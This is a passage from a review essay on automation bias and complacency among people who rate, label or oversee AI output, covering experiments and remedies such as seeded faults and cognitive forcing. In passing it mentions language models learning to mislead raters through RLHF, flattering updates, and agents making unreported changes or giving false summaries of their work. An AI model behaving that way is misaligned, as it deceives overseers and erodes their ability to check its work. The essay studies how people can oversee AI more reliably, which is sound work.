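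However, human raters don't respond to every superficial cue. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges changed their scores when an answer's content stayed the same but it gained cues such as academic-looking citations or a note that most reviewers had found it helpful. They tested people only on slight changes in length and tone, and people rated the altered answers about as highly as the originals. This is some evidence that people can see past small changes in wording, but citations or claims of popularity might still sway them as they swayed the models.

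### Expectations about the model

A rater may also know, or think they know, how good the model is. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models to generate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page that described the model accurately, as a better one, or as a worse one.

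Before the three tasks, people who had seen the inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had seen the understated one rated it at 4.79. After the tasks, the difference was smaller but remained. The quality of people's work depended on which model they had actually used, not on the description.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that users are "still rating the pitch, not the product". Their main evidence is that changes in people's impressions correlated with whether the model had met their expectations, not with the quality of the work. But someone who says a model beat their expectations will almost by definition think better of it than before. Both groups' impressions also moved toward the truth after only three tasks, so the quality of the work evidently mattered too.

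These were overall impressions of a model, so the experiment doesn't show that a rater would give the same answer a higher score under a more famous name. If that happened, I would call it an expectation effect and reserve "automation bias" for cases where the model's reputation replaces checking. There was a hint of automation bias in the acronym task, where submissions from people given the inflated description were about twice as close to the model's wording. But acronyms have no correct answer, so copying that wording wasn't necessarily a mistake.

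### Training on approval

Companies often train models on raters' pairwise comparisons through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A *reward model* learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell that an answer is wrong, this training rewards whatever made it look right. Researchers reported in 2024 that language models can learn to mislead people this way. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites that result among several problems with human ratings.

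*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and others, who examined preference data from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it more agreeable at the expense of truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, though this alone doesn't show that raters were to blame.

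Some of the preferences that go into training may also be weak. In Wu's own experiment, 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. On one trial in five, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

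The original choice doesn't show automation bias, because nothing had recommended either response. Accepting the page's false record of that choice is a little like complacency, but participants could no longer see the two responses side by side, so they could check the record only from memory. Some may also have noticed and not wanted to complain, since 40% showed some form of awareness. Still, the result means a rater's written reasons are poor evidence that they weighed the answers before choosing.

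Wu then trained reward models on data with some preferences reversed. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, which a company could easily overlook. Which preferences were reversed mattered much more. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference left the reward model largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed what it had learned. Raters also have the least reason to resist a suggestion when two answers are close.

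### Adding a verdict or evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared different kinds of AI help for raters. They asked crowdworkers to check the facts in single sentences written by the AI model Gemini. Another AI model searched the web for evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on each sentence. Across all 1,918 sentences, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, while people working alone were right 75.1% of the time.

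On those figures, a rater who copied all the AI's verdicts would do better than one who worked carefully and ignored them. Deferring to the AI is a mistake only where people do better than it does. Jain and colleagues used the AI's own confidence to find such cases. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

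Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives their accuracy on those 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |

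The harm in the last two rows is automation bias. Unaided raters did better on the same kind of sentence, so difficulty can't explain it, and the screen had warned raters that the verdict could be wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes the same risk, that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer. A verdict on its own did no significant harm, which fits the idea that the explanation helps persuade raters. But a verdict with only a confidence score also did harm, so the harm doesn't require an explanation.

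Some of these raters may also have skipped the evidence, in which case complacency contributed too.

Raters who saw only search results and evidence had no verdict to follow, so their mistakes were not automation bias. They could still have been complacent, for example by relying on the AI's quotations instead of searching for better ones. There was no sign of this, since they did slightly better than unaided raters even on the sentences that the AI got wrong.

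The benefit from evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Evidence raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, but this was the only significant improvement among nine kinds of help. If none of the nine had really worked, there would still be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look this good. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence made no significant difference, while the full output with a verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall.

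### Wrong advice to professionals

Crowdworkers may defer because they know little about the subject, but doctors can be misled too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

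Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Since the flawed advice had errors in only half of the cases, the drop in those cases was probably about 28 points. Even that average includes some physicians who never saw the bad advice, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

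The trial had no group that worked without advice. Correct recommendations presumably helped the comparison group, so part of the gap comes from help that the other physicians didn't get. We can't tell how many of those physicians would have diagnosed the three cases correctly on their own, and the "automation bias" in the paper's title applies only to the ones who would have.

The 2023 study of AI advice on mammograms, by Dratsch and others, found a much larger gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures for the study's 27 radiologists, who believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Here too, correct suggestions may have raised the first figure in each pair, but it's hard to believe that inexperienced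 readers would have misrated four in five mammograms without the wrong suggestions. Each suggestion was a category on a standard scale, so AI advice can evidently mislead people even without fluent text.

Bad advice sometimes has a milder effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When that answer was biased, their diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't change this. But physicians who kept their diagnosis may have sensibly ignored the advice. They also tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or bad, so many probably noticed something was wrong.

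### Suggested labels

Much rating work is labeling data, and AI models now often suggest the label first. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen showed a value "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves so they could control the errors.

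People caught 82% of the suggestions with a mistyped number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so it isn't clear how much automation bias contributed to these misses. In one table, the suggestion was technically correct but looked wrong, and 79% of people rejected it in favor of their own mistaken reading. This suggests that many people couldn't apply the rules.

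Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but a fuller analysis found no difference. People can accept a suggestion to avoid typing without trusting the AI.

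Attitudes to AI made a clearer difference. People with a favorable view accepted more of the wrong suggestions, and skeptical people were more accurate. Of the experiment's results, this one fits automation bias best. People whose first three suggestions were all wrong did about as well on the remaining seven as people whose first three were all correct. In older experiments a first failure put people on their guard, so three errors in a row might have been expected to do the same.

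Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels with crowdworkers who did not. They read 200 quotations from conversations about COVID vaccines in New York and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people labeled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, it chose 81% to 87%.

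This large effect may be better described as *anchoring* than as automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first value or option one sees, whatever its source. Some people saw the label "Suggested tags" and others saw "Suggested tags from AI", and the suggestions strongly influenced both groups. If raters had deferred because they trusted AI, mentioning AI should have made an obvious difference.

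It is also unclear whether the suggestions made the labels worse. Many of the themes had no single right answer, and a list of suggestions may remind people of a theme they would have overlooked. People applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them. Perhaps GPT-4 suggested it too often, or perhaps people without suggestions had forgotten it.

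The suggestions do inflate a model's score when someone uses the resulting labels to test that model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a standard measure that reaches 1 when the model's labels match the reference labels exactly. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, though the model had not improved. Adding more raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all have seen the same suggestions. The share of labels on which all five raters agreed rose from 8% to as much as 38%, which would normally be a sign of reliable data.

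### Do long shifts bring complacency back?

Having to respond to every permission prompt didn't keep Anthropic's testers attentive. Someone who has to enter a rating on every screen all day, alongside an AI verdict that is nearly always right, would be in much the same position.

Attention seems to fade as people rate more items. Kaufman and Murali gave each programmer only ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after ten. The emissions raters spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest.

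Faster work isn't necessarily careless, though. The emissions raters were learning the task, and everyone saw the same first three tables, which may just have taken longer to read. Total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although a fuller analysis found that slower people missed fewer errors. The raters also spent about the same time on right and wrong suggestions, 54 to 55 seconds.

Attention checks don't reveal much complacency either. Schroeder and colleagues mixed easy questions into the task to test whether people had understood it. People failed 11.6% of these, and the rate didn't differ significantly between those with and without suggestions. People with suggestions also took longer on each quotation, 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54. They spent some of that time on an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful, but they don't seem to have rushed through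 by clicking "agree". Easy questions could still miss complacency, since a bored rater may get them right and then overlook a subtle mistake.

Raters in Jain and colleagues' study became, if anything, more careful over time. Their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, while their average pace fell from 25 ratings an hour to 13. The pace may have slowed partly because some groups had to read AI material in the last round, and the less diligent raters may have dropped out. But learned carelessness would be expected to lower accuracy, not raise it.

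These figures compare rounds of the study, not the beginning and end of a shift. People could work one to three hours at a time, but the analysis used only each person's first 28 or 42 ratings. In the first round people completed 42 ratings on average, so this limit excluded at least a third of the work. Jain and colleagues set it to keep fast raters from dominating the results, which is reasonable, but it also removed the ratings most likely to show fatigue. At 25 ratings an hour, an eight-hour shift would contain 200.

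To measure the effect of a long shift, researchers could plant the same wrong answers early for some raters and late for others, and show a verdict to only some of the raters in each group. If raters without a verdict also got worse, tiredness or boredom would be the likely cause. If only those with a verdict got worse, they had probably come to rely on the verdicts because they were so often right.

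## Do remedies for one failure work on the other?

In the few experiments that counted both kinds of error, a remedy for one usually did not reduce the other. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training watched the system more closely afterwards, but were just as likely as other students to accept a wrong diagnosis. Teaching students about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but they still overlooked just as many events that the aid had not announced. Holding students accountable reduced both kinds of error, though a test with airline pilots found no significant effect. Nearly all of this evidence comes from older automation, and the few tests with AI have been less encouraging.

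### What people learn from a failure

Bahner and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a remedy for one failure works on the other. The aid in their AutoCAMS simulation both raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of the students, it also failed during training, giving no alarm for two of the ten faults. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so they could hardly overlook the missing alarms.

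Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly. It gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
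| Share of relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

People who had experienced missed alarms looked at the system about a third more often when no alarm was on, but they didn't check diagnoses any more thoroughly. The group that had only been warned about missed alarms caught up by the second one, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first.

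The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups had experienced two missed alarms in the five faults before the wrong diagnosis appeared. It therefore doesn't compare people who had experienced misses with people who hadn't. The checking scores don't have this problem because they come from the first nine faults. Judging by the 74%, two recent misses did little to make people doubt what the aid told them.

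The remedy also failed to carry over in the other direction. In a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, described by Bahner and colleagues, the students who met wrong diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked at the system no more often when the aid reported no fault. In a later experiment with 45 people, tested a week after training, those who had trained with missed alarms showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

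Both kinds of training raised the inspection rate, but only for the function that had failed. The effect of training therefore depends more on which of the aid's functions failed than on whether the problem is complacency or automation bias. Training with wrong diagnoses reduces commission errors partly by making people less likely to accept a diagnosis without opening the readings, which is a form of complacency.

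Bahner and colleagues regard this selectiveness as desirable, because people should distrust only what is unreliable. That makes sense if the other function is reliable. But a reviewer who has caught an agent making an unreported change has learned little about whether it reports test results honestly, and it would be a mistake to trust those results just because they have never been wrong so far. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function, which could mean many kinds of failure for an agent that edits files, runs tests, cites documentation and summarizes its own work.

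Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust could also spread from one function of a system to another. In the alarm experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms seemed to damage trust in the whole system. It isn't clear when distrust spreads this way.

### How long the lesson lasts

One wrong diagnosis from an aid can make people careful. In the second of their 2012 experiments, Manzey and colleagues had the aid give half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before giving everyone a wrong one at the end. Of the 44 students who were given the early wrong diagnosis, 2 followed the final one (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%).

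Among students who worked through the long session, trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and slowly recovered, but they kept opening 97.4% of the necessary readings. Students who had not experienced the early failure opened 92.0%. This difference is small compared with the difference in errors, so the early failure may also have made students take in more of what they opened. There were only 11 errors in total, too few to show how much of the difference came from opening more readings and how much from taking in more of them.

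Experiments with AI have found less benefit. After a coding agent visibly failed, seeing it complete one task correctly seemed to undo any extra alertness. Beck and colleagues' emissions raters did no better on later suggestions when the first three had all been wrong.

One possible reason is feedback. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair order leaves the warning light red, so the student soon finds out that the diagnosis was wrong. But a rater who accepts a wrong emissions figure may move on to the next table without finding out.

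### Getting people to look more

Several remedies are meant to raise the inspection rate directly. People caught far more of an automated routine's misses when its reliability varied, but no company is going to make its agent periodically less reliable to keep reviewers attentive.

Handing the job back from time to time is more practical. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people supervise automated engine gauges for three half-hour sessions while they did two other tasks. In the middle of the second session, some of them took over the gauges for ten minutes. Before that, everyone had caught few of the automation's failures. Afterwards, those who had taken over caught significantly more than those who had not.

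A programmer could do the same by completing every tenth task without the agent. She would lose some of the time the agent saves, but she should also keep up the skill she needs to recognize a fault, so this might raise the noticing rate too. We can't tell from the 1996 experiment whether it would make her more willing to reject bad advice, because the engine routine never recommended anything.

*Seeded faults* are faults that a manager plants in the work to see whether reviewers find them. Suppose an engineer reviews 400 transcripts a month, two of them contain a serious fault, and she has a 22% chance of catching each one. There is a 61% chance that she catches neither and learns nothing from them. If her manager plants 20 more, she should catch about four or five, and the manager can show her the 15 or 16 she missed.

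The best evidence for this comes from visual search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and in experiments published in 2007 they tried several ways to prevent this. Most failed, but interrupting the search now and then with a short burst of practice worked. During the practice, targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. They still missed fewer targets afterward, when targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

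Wolfe's group found that rarity mainly changed how much evidence people wanted before they reported a target, not how well they could tell targets from other objects. The practice therefore works partly by making people more willing to reject items, which could also produce more false alarms. A company that seeds faults should check whether its reviewers start rejecting good work more often.

The AutoCAMS results also suggest that if every planted fault is an unreported change to a file, reviewers may get better at finding unreported changes but go on believing false summaries. Planting both kinds of fault would be safer.

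Reducing the number of parallel tasks nearly eliminated missed failures when people had only gauges to watch, but it is unlikely to reduce automation bias as much. People who judged a web agent's answers one at a time still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones, and raters who checked single sentences still followed wrong verdicts. Neither experiment compared one task with several, so a lighter load may have reduced these errors without eliminating them.

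Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating the people who oversee agents, training them to recognize their own fatigue, and adding friction at important moments. Rotation should help with fatigue, but probably not with the habit of pressing "yes", since the next reviewer may have the same habit.

### Making wrong advice easier to resist

A person who knows only that an aid is right 90% of the time can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) therefore tested a display that showed the aid's confidence and updated it continually. Thirty instructor pilots flew a simulator in icing conditions with an aid that helped them detect and handle the ice. The 15 who saw the updated confidence had fewer stalls than the 15 who knew only the aid's overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. In the earlier formula,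 these are mostly gains in rejection.

The result has not carried over well to language models. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw the AI's verdict did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong, even when the screen also showed the AI's confidence. The AI was least confident on these sentences, so the display should have been especially useful there. Perhaps the raters paid more attention to the verdict than to the number beside it.

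A confidence display could also make complacency worse. The engineer would have good reason to skip steps that the agent marked as 99% certain. If the agent were overconfident about an unfamiliar kind of fault, she would skip the steps she most needed to check. Neither experiment measured this.

Another approach is for the aid to provide information and leave the decision to the person. An aid that only located the ice misled Sarter and Schroeder's pilots less than one that also recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's 2007 study of military command decisions, in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid named a single best option.

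But in Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, the version of the aid made no difference to commission errors. Only 14 students used each version, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The three versions may also have been too similar. All of them displayed a diagnosis, and accepting it largely determined which repair a student would order.

If so, leaving out the conclusion matters, not just leaving out the instruction that follows from it. That fits the results from Jain and colleagues, in which raters who saw evidence without a verdict did slightly better on the AI's mistakes than unaided raters. For the doctor with the wrong dose, a page from a drug reference would then be safer than the same page with "correct, high confidence" printed above it.

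### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing* methods, which are meant to keep people from accepting advice too quickly. The 199 participants chose how to cut carbohydrates from meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

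People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is an obstacle for a company that wants customers to keep using its product. The reduction in overreliance was greater for people who like effortful thinking. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tried a gentler design that showed only part of the AI's explanation, so people had to work out the rest, and this also reduced overreliance.

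A forced wait may increase checking. In a 2002 AutoCAMS study by Lorenz and others, which Manzey and colleagues describe, the most automated aid carried out its repair after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. People with this aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who had to make the repairs themselves. Agreeing quickly didn't get the repair done any sooner, so they gained nothing by skipping the check. In Manzey and colleagues' version, people could start the repair by confirming the diagnosis, and those with the most automated aid accepted diagnoses fastest. The contrast is suggestive, but practice and differences in time pressure make the 2002 result hard to interpret.

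Making people wait before they can respond may be the most promising link between the two sets of remedies, because it could lead them to inspect more as well as reject more. But a ten-second wait on each of 300 permission prompts a day takes 50 minutes, and a developer who has stopped reading will probably look at something else until the button becomes active. Delaying only the risky commands makes more sense, but then an automated check has to pick them out, and people may stop reading the rest.

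Judging before seeing the AI's advice also has limits. The pathology experts in Rosbach's study did this and still replaced some correct estimates with the AI's wrong ones. Judging first may have reduced such errors, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

This remedy is also hard to apply to an agent, since there is nothing to judge until the agent has done the work. The engineer could instead write down, before opening the transcript, what a good repair must do and what it must leave alone. "No deleted tests" would be an obvious item. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the people who missed a defect had checked something, but not the right thing, so a list like this might help more than simply resolving to be careful. It would still depend on the engineer thinking of the right items.

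### A display that softened the first failure

Some people accept bad advice because the evidence against it is hard to see. Wickens describes two experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati that dealt with this problem in air traffic control. The 48 participants across both experiments all had some experience as controllers. An aid suggested how to keep aircraft apart, for example by telling one to climb. It worked perfectly for several blocks of traffic and then, without warning, recommended a maneuver that would have brought two aircraft too close together.

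A normal radar screen shows traffic from above, so a controller can't easily picture what a climb will lead to. Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft's paths from the side. This display improved their routine performance a little and greatly reduced the harm from the first failure. Participants who had it were also better at answering questions about the traffic, such as questions about a particular flight's relative altitude.

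Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch" because the display reduced the harm from bad advice without losing the benefits of good advice. It made the dangerous climb easier to find and recognize, which should make people more likely both to inspect it and to notice the danger. The display should also help when advice is missing, since a conflict that the aid failed to mention would be just as visible, but the experiments tested only wrong advice.

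In a test with a web agent, the redesigned interface by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which linked a checklist to the agent's steps, did not help people catch more wrong answers. The side view may have worked better because a controller can see that a path is dangerous as soon as it appears on the screen, while someone using the checklist still has to read and judge each linked step. The biology laboratory's plot of a fly's front legs is closer to the side view, though some faults don't show up in it either.

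The 1997 experiment by Duley and others showed that putting evidence in front of people is not always enough, even when the evidence is simple. A display like the controllers' probably works best when the person already needs to look at it to do the job.

### Accountability

Accountability should reduce both failures, because people who expect to answer for mistakes have a reason to check everything, regardless of which functions have failed before. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 181 students in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

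Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

The two results are compatible. A student in a laboratory has little at stake, so telling them that they will have to explain themselves makes them much more accountable. An airline pilot is already responsible for the aircraft and its passengers, so an experimenter can't add much. By the same reasoning, extra accountability might help an anonymous crowdworker who rates answers more than a developer whose name is already on the code.

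What people are held accountable for also matters. A company that counts how many transcripts its reviewers finish in a day makes them accountable for speed, and they will probably read less of each one.

### Warnings, instructions and a second person

In her report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that tested three simpler remedies at once. The 144 students, working alone or in pairs, flew the same kind of simulated flights as in the 1999 study, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directives, and a second that they had to verify all of them. A third was told the same as the second, and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

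| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 (64%) |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 (55%) |
| Told they must verify, with both errors explained | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the explanation reliably reduced commission errors. The order to verify and the "Verify" prompt had no significant effect. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version of the experiment, also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

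This split is a little surprising, because the students had learned about both errors. Seeing a directive on the screen may remind people of what they learned about bad directives, while an unannounced event gives no reminder. But a reminder without an explanation isn't enough, since the "Verify" prompt didn't work.

Alberdi (2009) objects more generally to treating omission errors as complacency that training will cure. Even an experienced radar operator may miss a target that the software fails to highlight, although he would have found it unaided. If highlighting has changed where he looks first and how he judges an unmarked area, telling him to try harder doesn't address the cause.

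Warnings have not prevented automation bias in work with AI either. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study followed wrong verdicts even though they saw an on-screen warning that the AI could be mistaken. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on AI, and flawed advice still made their diagnoses worse. Neither study had an unwarned or untrained group for comparison, so the warnings and the course may have reduced the bias without eliminating it.

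In Skitka's experiment, pairs did no better than students working alone, which should worry anyone who relies on two people signing off. Students working alone missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people had watched independently and either could raise the alarm, both should have missed only about 10% (0.31 × 0.31).

The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to do, which probably made their monitoring worse. People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Those working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

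When two people review the same AI output, the same suggestion can also sway both of them, as GPT-4's labels swayed Schroeder and colleagues' raters. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they work separately, have enough time and don't see the AI's verdict or the first reviewer's. Skitka's experiment did not test that arrangement.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses both failures. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the article usually won't apply to an ordinary coding agent.

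Under the original Act, these rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The experiments only partly support the idea that awareness will help. After Skitka's students had automation bias explained to them, they followed fewer wrong directives, but they still followed 43% of them and were no better at noticing what the aid left out. One line about automation bias in a provider's user manual would be closer to the "Verify" prompt, which had no effect. Mitchell and colleagues make the related complaint that such frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require.

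The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate confirmation is an important difference from Skitka's experiment, in which the pairs worked side by side. But if both people see the same match with the same high score, their agreement may still be weaker evidence than it seems.

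### The remedies compared

In this table, complacency means missing a fault that no alert flagged, and automation bias means accepting wrong advice. "Untested" means the trials described above did not measure the effect.

| Remedy | Rate it should raise | Complacency | Automation bias | Tested with modern AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting missed alarms | Inspection | Helps | No effect | No |
| Meeting wrong advice | Inspection, noticing | No effect | Mixed | Partly (suggestions labeled as AI) |
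| Varied reliability | Inspection | Helps | Untested | No |
| Handing the task back | Inspection, noticing | Helps | Untested | No |
| Practice with common targets and feedback | Inspection, rejection | Helps | Untested | No |
| Fewer parallel tasks | Inspection | Helps | Untested | No |
| Confidence display | Rejection | Untested | Mixed | Yes |
| Information without a recommendation | Rejection | Untested | Mixed | Yes |
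| Cognitive forcing | Noticing, rejection | Untested | Helps | Partly (simulated AI) |
| Side view of air traffic | Inspection, noticing | Untested | Helps | No |
| Checklist linked to an agent's steps | Inspection, noticing | Untested | No effect | Yes |
| Accountability | Inspection, rejection | Mixed | Mixed | No |
| Order or prompt to verify | Inspection | No effect | No effect | No |
| Explaining both errors | Inspection, rejection | No effect | Helps | No |
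| Second person working alongside | Inspection, rejection | No effect | No effect | No |
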